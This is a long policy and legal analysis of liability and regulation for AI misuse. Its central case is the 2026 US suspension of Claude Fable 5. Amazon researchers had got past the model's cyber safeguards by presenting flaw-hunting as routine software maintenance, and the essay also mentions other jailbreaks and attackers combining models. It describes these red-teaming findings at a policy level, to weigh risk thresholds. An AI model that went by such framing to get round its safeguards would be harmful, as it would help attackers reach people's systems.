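AI models differ too much for *Sindell*'s market-share rule to fit them well. A company with 40% of all users and an excellent classifier may be responsible for far less misuse than a company with 5% of users and hardly any safeguards, yet under the rule the careful company would pay eight times as much. In most cases the victim would not need the rule, because the attacker's computer or the developers' logs would show which model was used. The difficult cases would be those where an attacker ran an open-weight model privately and destroyed the evidence.

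A developer that argues criminals could use any leading model interchangeably concedes the similarity that a *Sindell* plaintiff has to prove. Evidence that its safeguards were much better than its rivals' would protect it from that claim but undermine its argument that the criminal could easily have switched.

*Hall* is a closer match, since about as many companies develop frontier AI as Weinstein had in mind, and they cooperate through bodies such as the Frontier Model Forum. But a shared weakness is not enough under *Hall*. A plaintiff would need evidence that the companies jointly controlled the risk, for example by agreeing not to adopt a certain safeguard. Publishing jailbreak research or comparing test methods does not amount to such an agreement.

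### The joint suit against five developers

A lawsuit filed in San Francisco on 12 November 2026 treats the industry's shared problems as a reason to act against all the leading companies at once. Four nonprofit groups, including the consumer organisation Public Citizen, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) calls the defendants the "Frontier AI Companies" and alleges that none has a reliable way to control its systems.

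The groups rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets private parties ask a court to stop unlawful or unfair business practices. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), they object to five practices, including releasing systems that pose catastrophic risks and systems that hack other people's computers. They also call the companies' conduct a public nuisance, meaning an unreasonable interference with the public's health, safety or use of property.

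The nonprofits want a court order that would stop each company from developing or releasing anything more capable than its best system on the day they sued. EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026) reports that the order would also bar the companies from letting AI systems independently conduct or direct research into more capable ones.

Because the groups want an order about future conduct, they don't have to prove which company's model injured a particular person, but they do have to show that the companies' conduct cost them money or property. The groups say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the dangers of AI (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). The California Supreme Court accepted a similar kind of loss in a 2023 case that a doctors' association brought against the insurer Aetna,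 so this part of their case is plausible.

California courts have also let public nuisance claims succeed against several manufacturers together. In *People v. ConAgra Grocery Products Co.* (2017), a state appeals court held three companies responsible for cleaning up lead paint in older homes, although nobody had shown whose paint was in which house. The companies had promoted lead paint for indoor use while knowing it was dangerous. A court could treat AI companies' public warnings about their own technology as similar evidence that they knew of the danger. However, the lead paint was already in people's homes, while much of the harm the nonprofits fear has not happened. A judge may also think legislators should decide whether to halt an entire field of research.

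The companies can't answer this lawsuit by saying everyone does the same thing, since that is what the nonprofits allege. They could still make a version of the substitution argument, because an order against five American companies would not stop foreign developers from building more capable models. That would be a reason to doubt how much the order would achieve, but it would not make the companies' conduct lawful.

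Cooperation could reduce each company's fear of losing customers by acting alone, but it also creates legal risks. Bot Mutiny notes that a separate lawsuit accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business of illegally agreeing to slow AI development. Companies may face a claim that they restricted competition if they jointly slow down, or a claim like the one in *Hall* if they jointly reject a safeguard.

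As of 13 November, no court had ruled on the nonprofits' claims and no defendant had filed a response.

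## Acting against one developer first: the suspension of Claude Fable 5

The nonprofits sued five companies at once, but in June 2026 the US government acted against Anthropic alone, over a jailbreak of Fable 5. Anthropic was right that the jailbreak gave users little they couldn't already get from other models. That didn't make Fable 5 as safe as its rivals, because a wider failure of its safeguards would have given users abilities that no rival had. US law generally lets an agency start with one firm while others carry on. A developer that objects usually needs evidence of an improper motive, and in an export-control case it may struggle to get a court to consider the objection.

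### From release to restoration

Anthropic released Fable 5 on Tuesday 9 June. It had told the government several times that the release was coming and had heard no objection, according to a source close to the company in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Amazon researchers tested the model that week. By presenting the work as ordinary software maintenance, they got Fable to identify security flaws that its safeguards should have stopped it from looking for.

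Amazon told Anthropic about the finding. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials during a call about something else, and they encouraged him to speak to the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Jassy also told Bessent he was worried about the cyber capabilities of every leading model, including those from other companies. Amazon has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, so it had little financial reason to exaggerate. At least five other companies also called senior officials that evening and the next morning.

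On Friday 12 June, according to an official, the administration spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said that a call at 1 p.m. gave the company 90 minutes to take down Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because of a "national security threat", with no further details. At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to either model. US export rules can treat sharing technology with a foreigner inside the country as an export to that person's home country, so the order covered even Anthropic's foreign employees. By about 10 p.m. both models were offline worldwide.

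Anthropic sent technical staff to Washington that weekend, but by 16 June the talks had ended without agreement. On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 US companies and government agencies. He lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day.

The conditions were fairly general. The Jerusalem Post's *Curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models lifted by US Commerce Department* quotes a letter in which Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to detect and address security risks in the models, to work with the government on standards and releases for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. Anthropic also promised to give officials early access to its most capable new models and their safeguards for testing. Earlier in June, officials had insisted on safeguards that nobody could bypass, according to press accounts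 that Herrera and Nolan cite. No developer could have met that demand, and the published conditions don't include it.

### What each side said

In its statement on the night of the shutdown, Anthropic argued that the jailbreak had achieved very little, since the flaws it had seen were minor and already known. It also objected to recalling a model used by hundreds of millions of people over one narrow jailbreak, and said that such a standard would halt new releases across the industry. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a transparent and fair statutory process based on technical facts.

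The warning about halting all releases is sound only if the government's rule was that any narrow jailbreak justifies a recall. Officials seem to have had a different rule. One told Axios that any model at or above the level of Mythos would have to go through the administration. Under that rule, a jailbreak of GPT-5.5 would not have led to a recall, and most of the industry could have carried on.

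David Sacks, a presidential adviser and until recently the White House's AI czar, gave the administration's side on 13 June. He said that officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. Sacks wrote that the government had then imposed the controls "reluctantly", according to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026).

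In a post reproduced in *Export Control for Fable and Mythos* (2026), Sacks called Fable "Mythos with guardrails". His main argument was that if the guardrails fail, people who shouldn't have Mythos get its abilities. He thought it was Anthropic's job to patch any vulnerability, "big or small", and pointed out that the company had described Mythos as dangerous and asked for regulation. This was a fair criticism, because a company that says a model is too dangerous for the public can hardly expect officials to treat a flaw in that model's safeguards as routine.

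Whether Anthropic really refused is harder to settle. It says that the government gave it only verbal evidence, and nobody could train and test a new classifier in 90 minutes. But a source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that officials would never have acted if Anthropic had "moved to fix or pause access" instead of dismissing the finding as isolated. If that is accurate, the government objected mostly to how Anthropic responded to a warning, and pointing to rivals' weaknesses does not address that objection. Anthropic might have satisfied both sides by temporarily blocking more security work in Fable, which is close to what it eventually did.

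### An outside expert reads the Amazon report

Anthropic showed the Amazon report to Katie Moussouris, the founder of Luta Security, who had set up programmes for reporting software flaws at Microsoft and the Pentagon. She believed she was the only outside expert who had read it. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she argued that the researchers had not bypassed anything important. In her view, Fable had found a flaw, repaired it and tested the repair, which is what defenders need an AI model to do.

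Moussouris also predicted that the behaviour "cannot meaningfully be fixed" without making the model worse for defenders. She was half right, because Anthropic's new classifier almost always stops the technique but raises more false alarms. Blocked requests go to Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic says could find the same flaws. The fix therefore did very little to hinder an attacker who wanted only those flaws, and it mostly inconvenienced honest programmers.

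About 100 security professionals signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. *‘Fix this code’* (Kahn, 2026) reports their argument that Mythos-class models are good at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good". That is hard to reconcile with Mythos 5 scoring far higher than GPT-5.5 on the ExploitBench test. Moussouris acknowledged that her colleagues had not yet read the Amazon report. Her own account is good evidence of what the researchers did, but neither she nor the signatories could tell from that report what a more serious jailbreak would unlock.

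### What the comparison with other models established

Anthropic later named eight models that could reproduce the report's one demonstration of how to exploit a flaw. Five were its own, from the small Claude Haiku 4.5 up to Opus 4.8. The others were OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The list includes nothing from Google, Meta or SpaceX, so it doesn't establish that the whole industry was in the same position. But an attacker needs only one substitute, so the jailbreak added almost no risk on these tasks. An order against Anthropic could not stop anyone from using Kimi.

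Anthropic ran this comparison itself and had an obvious interest in the result. The government's evidence is even harder to assess. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that the order came from "our evaluation of the risks" and not from a phone call. When members asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he said another part of the department was responsible for assessments, according to S&P Global (2026).

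The larger limitation is that Amazon's test was too easy to measure what only the strongest model could do. Moussouris wrote that the researchers used software with publicly known flaws and new code in which they had planted others. Weaker models could find these flaws too.

The government could reply that it was worried about the next jailbreak. In that case the question is how much a narrow jailbreak reveals about the chance of a broad one. Suppose officials had thought there was a 20% chance that Fable's safeguards were weak enough for criminals to reach the full abilities underneath. Suppose also that testers find some narrow jailbreak in 99% of weak systems and 95% of strong ones. By Bayes' rule, finding one raises the chance that the safeguards are weak to

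(0.2 × 0.99) / (0.2 × 0.99 + 0.8 × 0.95) ≈ 0.21

These figures are invented, but they show where the shared-weakness argument helped Anthropic. If nearly every model has a narrow jailbreak, finding one in Fable was unsurprising. Amazon had its result within two days of the release, and that speed was more informative. If testers succeed that quickly against 90% of weak systems and 50% of strong ones, the chance that Fable was a weak system rises from 20% to 31%.

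Officials had better evidence available than the Amazon report. The UK AI Security Institute's jailbreak of Fable already worked for some multi-step attacks, which was directly relevant to Sacks's fear that someone would reach the underlying model.

Even so, the order was a strange remedy for a jailbreak. If Anthropic had been able to check nationality, the order would have let American criminals keep using the unrepaired model and prevented Anthropic's foreign engineers from helping to repair it. The order also covered Mythos 5, whose approved users had little need for a jailbreak because the model had fewer safeguards.

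The order makes more sense as a response to foreign access. Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* reported that officials suspected a group with links to China had reached Mythos. An Anthropic spokesperson said the White House had not raised this suspicion in their talks about the jailbreak. Lutnick's letter did not mention cybersecurity, according to Gizmodo. If Chinese access was a real motive, comparing Fable's safeguards with those of other models would not have addressed that concern.

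### How the government treated OpenAI

No rival appears to have received a similar order since, but these letters are confidential, so one could exist without the public knowing.

OpenAI came closest to receiving similar treatment. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported on 25 June that officials had asked the company to offer GPT-5.6 only to partners the government approved. About 20 organisations received it at first, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* (2026). OpenAI released it to everyone on 9 July, 13 days after the limited launch, while Fable had been offline for almost 19 days.

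A source told Axios that the government stepped in because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability. This fits officials' June explanation that they were concerned about any model above a certain capability level, not Anthropic in particular. It also undercuts an early reason for suspicion. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, had noted reports three days after the Fable order that the government had no plans to place similar controls on comparably capable models.

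The two companies still had very different experiences. OpenAI negotiated before its launch and never had to withdraw a product, while Anthropic faced a 90-minute deadline and the threat of criminal penalties. This was partly because Fable was already public when the government acted. OpenAI's cooperation was also less voluntary than it sounds, because the company had just seen what happened to Anthropic. Kessler told the House committee that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the government's voluntary testing programme.

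### When an agency may start with one firm

Companies have long complained that regulators should not restrict them for practices their competitors continue. The leading case on this complaint is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Moog Industries, Inc. v. FTC* (1958). The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had ordered Moog, which made car parts, to stop charging competing customers different prices. Moog asked for a delay until its competitors were under similar orders. It argued that it would lose money if they could keep using the pricing it had to give up, according to Chen, in *Moog Industries, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission*.

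The Supreme Court left the timing to the FTC. An agency has limited money and staff, and it knows its industry, so it is better placed than a judge to decide whether to deal with firms together or one at a time. A court should overturn that choice only for a "patent abuse of discretion", and only if the firm first raised the objection with the agency. An AI developer that wants equal treatment should therefore ask the agency for it, in writing, before going to court.

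Nine years later, Universal-Rundle, which sold plumbing fixtures, came close to winning this argument. Its smaller customers could not use the 10% discount it gave on full truckloads, but it had only 5.75% of the national market, and larger competitors offered similar discounts. The Seventh Circuit held that the FTC could not pursue Universal-Rundle alone (*FTC Proceeding Without Industrywide Enforcement*, *Washington Law Review*).

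The Supreme Court reversed that decision in *FTC v. Universal-Rundle Corp* (1967). Chief Justice Warren found the evidence about competitors inconclusive because it did not show that their discounts were illegal in the same way. The law banned only discounts that could harm competition, so two companies might offer the same discount and only one break the law. But Warren also wrote that the FTC could not arbitrarily destroy one of many lawbreakers in an industry.

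An AI developer would have the same difficulty as Universal-Rundle. Proving that rivals' models also have jailbreaks would not be enough, just as proving that rivals also gave discounts was not enough. The developer would have to show that those jailbreaks made the other models about as dangerous as its own. Anthropic's tests showed this for the tasks in the Amazon report, but not for the abilities of Mythos as a whole.

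But neither case fully supports what the government did in June. Moog and Universal-Rundle had both lost at the FTC after hearings on whether they had broken the law, and their remaining complaint was about timing. Anthropic had no hearing, and Lutnick was imposing a new requirement, not enforcing an old one. The two decisions help the government explain why it could start with Anthropic, but they don't help it show that the order was lawful.

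Anthropic also could not normally sue to make the government act against OpenAI. The Supreme Court held in *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985) that courts generally may not review an agency's refusal to take enforcement action.

### Equal protection and retaliation

The Constitution's guarantee of equal protection limits the government's power to single out one firm, but it protects most businesses only weakly. In *Village of Willowbrook v. Olech* (2000), a village would connect Grace Olech's home to the water supply only if she gave up a strip of land 33 feet wide, although it had asked her neighbours for 15 feet. She said officials were angry about an earlier lawsuit. The Supreme Court let her case go ahead because the government may not intentionally treat one person worse than others in the same situation without a rational basis.

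Anthropic would struggle to meet that test. The government could say that Fable was the only public model built on one as capable as Mythos, and that would be a rational basis even if the order was unwise. The Supreme Court also narrowed the test in *Engquist v. Oregon Department of Agriculture* (2008). It gave the example of a police officer who stops one driver on a road where everyone is speeding. That driver can't claim unequal treatment merely because the officer let the others go. *Engquist* involved a public employee, and lower courts disagree about how far its reasoning extends to regulators.

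Retaliation is a more promising claim. The First Amendment bars officials from punishing a company for what it says, even with a power they could otherwise use lawfully. The usual test comes from *Mt. Healthy City School District v. Doyle* (1977), a case about a teacher who lost his job after calling a radio station. The plaintiff must show that protected speech was a substantial reason for the punishment. The government can then win by proving that it would have done the same without the speech.

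Anthropic had some evidence that the administration was hostile to it. Earlier in the year it had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, and the administration had labelled it a supply-chain risk. After the Fable order, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that "every passing day" proved the Pentagon had been right to throw the company out. Kahn reported that an unnamed official had also complained to Axios that Anthropic had turned to Moussouris, whom the administration regarded as a "radical Democrat".

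Sacks, however, denied any link with the earlier disputes. The warning came from Amazon, an Anthropic investor that had no part in them, and the government restricted OpenAI's comparable model within two weeks. Those facts would help the government prove that it would have acted even without the disputes. Judges also tend to defer to officials on national security. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that a federal court in California found one version of the supply-chain label to be unconstitutional retaliation, while an appeals court upheld a parallel version under another law.

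A shared weakness can be valuable evidence in a retaliation case. In *Nieves v. Bartlett* (2019), the Supreme Court held that someone who claims that the police arrested him for his speech usually loses if they had good grounds for the arrest. It made an exception for offences that the police normally ignore. If everyone jaywalks at a certain corner and officers arrest only the man who has been criticising them, that suggests they arrested him for the criticism. *Nieves* is about arrests, but the same inference could help a developer. If regulators routinely ignored narrow jailbreaks and then recalled the model of a company that had criticised them, the jailbreaks in everyone else's models would be good evidence of retaliation. The developer might then have a good case against the order, even though its model was still flawed.

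### Why a court might never decide

The Administrative Procedure Act ordinarily lets a company ask a federal judge to set aside an agency's decision as arbitrary, but the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts most export control decisions from that review. A developer can still argue that an order violates the Constitution or that the department plainly exceeded its powers.

Proving that the department exceeded its powers is difficult. The Commerce Department had put a Chinese textile company on a trade blacklist over forced labour, and the company argued that the statute did not allow blacklisting for human rights abuses. In *Changji Esquel Textile Co. v. Raimondo* (2022), the federal appeals court in Washington, DC, refused to suspend the listing because the company had not shown that the department had violated a clear command in the statute.

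The legal basis for the Fable order was open to question. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that Lutnick relied on a rule about military-intelligence uses in a few countries, including China and Russia, but applied it to foreigners from every country. Fable's users also never receive the model. They send questions over the internet and get answers back, and the department has said in the past that potential access to a technology alone doesn't count as a release of it. In January, the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests many members thought existing law did not cover it.

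Rozenshtein found the legal framework at least plausible. The rules define technology to include information necessary to develop or use controlled items, and a model's answer about how to carry out a cyberattack might qualify. Because both sides have respectable arguments, a court that followed *Changji Esquel* could uphold the order even if it thought the government's reading was probably wrong.

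The Next Web (2026) reported that one customer, Legion LegalTech, which had built its service on Fable, sued on 23 June and asked a judge in Washington to cancel the order. Lutnick lifted the controls a week later, which probably left the judge with little to decide. The same thing could easily happen again, because an order can do most of its damage in a few days, and a company that wants its product back has good reason to negotiate rather than litigate for months.

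### A standing process for jailbreak reports

Because courts offer so little protection, the procedure before an order matters more. CNAS proposed a permanent procedure on 26 June, while Fable was still offline. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the National Security Agency would receive reports of new jailbreaks, reproduce each attack and its variants, and test them on models from across the industry. They would rate each jailbreak's severity, including how dangerous the abilities it unlocked were and how many people could copy the technique. Officials would then choose a response to match, ranging from a simple patch to limiting access to verified users to a complete shutdown.

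Running each attack on other companies' models would have answered the main factual question about Fable. Anthropic said on 12 June that other models could do the same thing, but officials had only the company's word for this and did not believe that it made the jailbreak harmless. A government laboratory could have checked the claim in a few days, and could also have tried variants of the attack to learn whether a broader jailbreak was close. If rivals' models had proved equally vulnerable, officials would have had to explain why they were acting against only one company, or act against the others too.

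A process like this would also protect the flow of information it depends on, because a developer that expects a careful assessment has less reason to withhold its own test results. *‘It’s not a jailbreak’* (Ma, 2026) reports that Ben Murphy, of the Institute for Progress think tank, warned after the order that AI companies might become less willing to discuss vulnerabilities with the government. Anthropic had given officials early access to Mythos and warned them of its dangers, and it was the first company to have a model suspended.

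Officials need some power to act at once, because waiting several days for a laboratory report could be a serious mistake if a jailbreak gives criminals the full abilities of a model like Mythos. But a temporary measure can be much narrower than the June order. Officials could require the developer to block the affected kind of request for everyone, or limit it to verified users, until the tests are complete. That would have stopped both American and foreign attackers while letting the rest of Fable's users keep working.

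## Relative and absolute safety thresholds compared

Officials could test a jailbreak on every company's model to find out whether the weakness is shared, but they would still need a rule for how much risk is too much. A shared weakness counts in the developer's favour under a relative threshold, which depends on what rivals' models or other tools can already do, but not under an absolute one. If developers only have to avoid being much worse than one another, nothing limits the total risk. But a developer that is the only one to obey a strict limit may give up a useful product without making anyone safer. The best arrangement for models that could enable misuse is an absolute limit on risk that binds every developer, with comparisons between developers allowed only below it.

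### Building an absolute threshold

An absolute risk threshold limits how likely a harm of a given severity may be. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives examples from older industries. In US aviation, the chance of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight hour. Britain's nuclear regulator calls a risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant each year, and broadly acceptable below one in a million. Whether a plant meets these limits does not depend on how safe other plants are.

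AI companies mostly use capability thresholds, such as whether a model could help a novice make a known biological weapon. Capability is an imperfect guide to risk, which also depends on how many people would try to cause harm and how well prepared society is. Koessler and colleagues therefore suggest first deciding how much risk is tolerable. Analysts would then trace how a model's abilities could lead to harm, and work out which abilities would push the risk over the limit and which safeguards would bring it back under. Testers would check for those abilities, which are much easier to measure than the risk itself.

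Companies currently set most of these limits for themselves. Koessler and colleagues think regulators have the best claim to set them, since the limit determines how much danger the public must accept. Whoever sets the limit should do so before the model exists, because a company that has already paid for a model has a strong incentive to find its risks acceptable. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) likewise proposes dividing expected harm into bands and fixing the response to each in advance.

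### Building a relative threshold

A relative threshold limits marginal risk, so the result depends on the baseline. Suppose novices complete 60% of a test attack with a new model, 58% with a rival's, 55% with the developer's previous model and 10% with only a search engine. The new model adds two percentage points over the rival's model, five over the previous model and 50 over the search engine.

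*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* (Alaga and Chen, 2025) found that developers' safety policies are inconsistent about which baseline they use. A pre-AI baseline leaves out modern AI systems. A post-AI baseline includes the most dangerous models already available, so the least careful developer can set the standard for everyone else.

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) cites a principle in European transport regulation that a new system must be at least as safe overall as the existing state of the art. This works well when a new signalling system replaces an old one. But a new AI model is usually added to the models already available, so the total risk can rise even if the new model is no riskier than the others.

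### Where marginal-risk analysis came from

Marginal risk became prominent in AI policy through the debate over open-weight models. In early 2024 the US Commerce Department had to prepare a report for the president on the benefits and risks of these models. Some researchers had warned that open models could give accurate information about dangerous pathogens, and others replied that this information was already on the internet. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) proposed assessing marginal risk, meaning the risk an open model adds beyond that already posed by closed models and older technology.

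Kapoor and colleagues' method has six steps. An analyst identifies the threat and the likely attackers, estimates the risk without open models, and describes society's existing defences. The analyst then looks for evidence of added risk, considers how easily new defences could reduce it, and states what remains uncertain. Kapoor and colleagues applied the method to seven earlier studies of misuse and found six incomplete.

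They also tried the method themselves. They judged that open models added little risk in automated searches for software flaws, because attackers already had tools for it. The added risk was considerable for fake sexual images of real people, since users could customise an open model to depict a particular person, and many had done so.

The conclusion about software flaws is out of date now that Mythos 5 finds and exploits them better than all but the most skilled people. Kapoor and colleagues expected the risk to change as models improved. They also warned that their method isn't enough to decide what to release, because it doesn't weigh benefits against added risk or cover unforeseen dangers. A company that goes from "this model adds little risk" to "we may release it" is also assuming that the existing risk is tolerable.

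Developers have used this comparison for real releases. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) describes OpenAI comparing its open-weight model gpt-oss with three that anyone could already download: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. OpenAI relied on this comparison more than in earlier releases because it could do little about misuse once people had the weights. In November, the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) still recommended such comparisons but noted that most evaluations don't make them systematically. It also warned that a comparison on the day of release doesn't establish how much harm will follow, because users can retrain an open model afterwards.

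### Anthropic's scale for rating jailbreaks

Anthropic's draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, from July 2026, shows how a relative measure works in detail. Reviewers score each jailbreak on four axes.

| Axis | What it measures | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Widely available tools can do the same | The model produces expert-level work or greatly speeds up experts |
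| Breadth | How many targets or kinds of attack it works on | One software flaw | Many different targets or techniques |
| Ease of weaponization | How much effort it takes to turn the technique into an attack | Skilled prompting and many retries | Success on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | Months of specialist work, or a trusted finder who keeps it secret | Already public |

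The combined score gives one of five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Reviewers can raise the level if they think it understates the danger, but they can't lower it. If the capability gain is zero, however, scoring stops and the jailbreak gets CJS-0, even if it is easy to use and already public.

In the earlier Log4Shell example, the rating falls to zero because, as Anthropic puts it, "the baseline moved". That makes sense, since every scanner now detects the flaw and defenders have had years to repair it. But the baseline can also move because a rival releases a model with the same dangerous ability. In its June outline of the scale, Anthropic counted other, weaker AI models among existing tools. The capability gain could then fall to zero, as it would if the danger had passed, even though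 attackers had more help available than before.

Anthropic reasonably argues that if many models can find a software flaw, it is better to let Fable find it too, so that defenders can repair it. This argument is persuasive when a repair exists and people install it. It is much less persuasive for biological weapons, because defenders cannot distribute a fix for a virus as they can for software.

The comparison is most useful for deciding which jailbreaks to fix first. If one jailbreak gives attackers something new and another gives them what they can get from an ordinary scanner, the first is more urgent. But Anthropic also wants the scale to help governments and developers discuss risk, and notes that governments have no agreed standard for when to act. A government that used only the scale to decide whether a model should stay on the market could overlook a serious danger because several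 companies had created it.

### Three invented examples

The figures below are invented. They measure harm in arbitrary units per year and assume that society will accept no more than 20.

Suppose that five companies offer models that criminals can use interchangeably, and that the models together enable 100 units of harm. If one company withdrew, criminals would use the other four and still cause 100 units. Given the other four, each model therefore adds

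100 − 100 = 0

All five companies could pass a relative test even though the total harm is five times the cap. The effect of any one company leaving is correctly measured as zero, but adding the five zeros doesn't give the effect of all five leaving, which would prevent 100 units of harm.

Real models are not perfect substitutes, so their marginal risk is rarely exactly zero. *marginal risk is bs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that with three to ten leading developers, one developer's marginal risk should be only three to ten times smaller than the total. A commenter responded with the case of three developers, each with an independent 80% chance of causing a disaster. The third developer raises the chance of at least one disaster from 96% to 99.2%, adding only 3.2 percentage points. If each developer's chance is 1%, the third raises the total from about 2% to about 3%, adding nearly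 its full 1 percentage point. Marginal risk therefore understates a developer's danger most when the other developers are also very dangerous.

In the second example, a regulator allows each release to be 10% riskier than the last. If the first model enables 10 units of harm and eight more releases follow, the last enables

10 × 1.1⁸ ≈ 21.4

After eight increases of 10%, risk has more than doubled (1.1⁸ ≈ 2.14) and passed the cap, although every release obeyed the rule. With a release every six weeks, this would take less than a year. Cutting the allowance to 5% would only delay this until the fifteenth increase. Even a rule that allowed no increase could fail if the tests were too imprecise to detect a 10% change.

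The third example returns to the five interchangeable models. One developer voluntarily adopts the cap of 20, can't meet it, and withdraws its model while the other four stay. Criminals switch to those four, so harm remains at 100. Honest users lose the benefit of the withdrawn model, but if they can switch as easily as criminals, they lose only whatever it did better and the time it takes to move. The withdrawal also sends customers to companies that didn't accept the cap. If all five developers had been required to meet the cap at the same time, criminals would have had no unsafe model to switch to.

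### The case for comparing models

The best argument for a relative threshold is that absolute risk is very hard to estimate. Catastrophes are rare, and past cases are a poor guide to new models. Suppose analysts think that between 10 and 1,000 criminals will attempt an attack each year, that between 1% and 20% will succeed, and that each success will cost between $1 million and $50 million. Multiplying these figures gives an estimate of annual damage anywhere from $100,000 to $10 billion.

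A comparison between two models can avoid much of this uncertainty. If N is the number of attackers, s the chance that each succeeds and H the harm from each success, then

(N × s₁ × H) / (N × s₂ × H) = s₁ / s₂

N and H cancel out if the same attackers would try the same attack with either model. Testers can estimate the remaining ratio in a laboratory. *MARIA* (2025) makes a similar case for comparing a new AI system with the process it would replace when nobody can check either one against the right answers.

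A ratio can't show whether a risk is acceptable. Doubling a risk may be tolerable if it starts at $100,000 a year, but not if it starts at $10 billion. Anyone using a relative threshold therefore still has to judge whether the absolute risk at the baseline is tolerable.

Comparing companies is also harder than comparing two models in one laboratory. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) points out that a developer would have to know what its rival's model can do and how well the rival's safeguards work. Companies keep some of that information secret. Anthropic wasn't even certain whether its own Claude Opus 4 had passed a capability threshold when it released the model with stronger safeguards. A developer under commercial pressure may also be too ready to conclude that its rival is worse.

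Even if the developer is right about its rival, lowering its own safeguards leaves the risk of misuse unchanged only if criminals know about the rival's model, can easily switch to it, and gain nothing from using both models together. Williams and colleagues doubt that these conditions usually hold. A criminal may choose a famous model over a more dangerous one they have never heard of. Trajectory Labs' tests of Fable 5.1, in which a second model supplied critical steps, show that attackers can also combine models.

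Another argument for comparison is that it avoids pointless sacrifices like the one in the third example. Williams and colleagues mention a parallel in biology, where one more laboratory working with a virus may add relatively little risk if several already do. But those laboratories are strictly regulated, so a regulator has already considered whether the existing risk is acceptable. An AI developer that reasons the same way without such a decision is assuming that the baseline is safe enough.

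### The case for a fixed limit

An absolute threshold applies to total harm, which is what matters to the people who suffer it. It also lets regulators treat different dangers consistently. If they measure cyberattacks and biological attacks by expected deaths or financial losses, they can apply the same limit to both. With separate capability thresholds, they might unknowingly accept far more risk from one than from the other.

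The main objection to an absolute threshold is that the risk estimates it depends on may be unreliable. Aviation regulators can draw on long records of flights and component failures, while AI developers face attackers who change their methods. Koessler and colleagues also warn that a strict numerical limit gives companies a reason to produce low estimates. For now, they recommend using risk estimates to inform decisions but not to determine them.

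Uncertainty about harm is a good reason not to rely on a precise figure, but it doesn't justify having no limit. If the estimated harm lies between $100,000 and $10 billion a year, a regulator can still conclude that it is below a limit of $20 billion. If the limit is $1 billion, the estimate is too wide to show whether the harm is below it, and the regulator has to decide whether the developer or the public bears the burden of that uncertainty. It could require stronger safeguards until the developer produces better evidence, or allow the release and accept that the public may face more risk than intended.

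A regulator also has to say whose risk the cap covers. In the first example, if the 100 units were divided equally among the five companies, each would meet a cap of 20, but the total would still be 100. For interchangeable models, the cap has to apply to the combined harm.

### Mixed rules

Britain's nuclear rules combine a fixed ceiling on risk with a cost test below it. When a risk falls between the unacceptable and broadly acceptable levels, the operator must reduce it until the cost of further measures would be "grossly disproportionate" to their benefits. This test can require more than the Hand formula. In the earlier invented example, verified access cost $150 million and prevented $100 million in harm, so it failed Hand's test. A regulator using the nuclear approach might still require it, because a cost 1.5 times the benefit may not be grossly disproportionate.

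An AI regulator could use comparisons in the same middle range, for example by letting a developer relax a classifier when existing scanners can already do what it blocks. Fable's safeguards already combine fixed and relative limits. Anthropic aims to block help with ransomware and with sabotaging power or water systems, whatever other models allow. When users ask Fable to find software flaws, Anthropic aims to block only searches for flaws that other widely available models can't easily find. As those models improve, Fable will block fewer of these searches. But Anthropic chose both limits, and they don't bind its competitors.

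An industry-wide ceiling would stop the eighth increase in the second example. The five interchangeable models together would also exceed it, and the regulator would have to require changes to all five because criminals could switch to any model left unchanged. A national ceiling can't fully control foreign services or recall weights already downloaded. For abilities already available through those routes, spending on defences may do more good than further restricting domestic companies.

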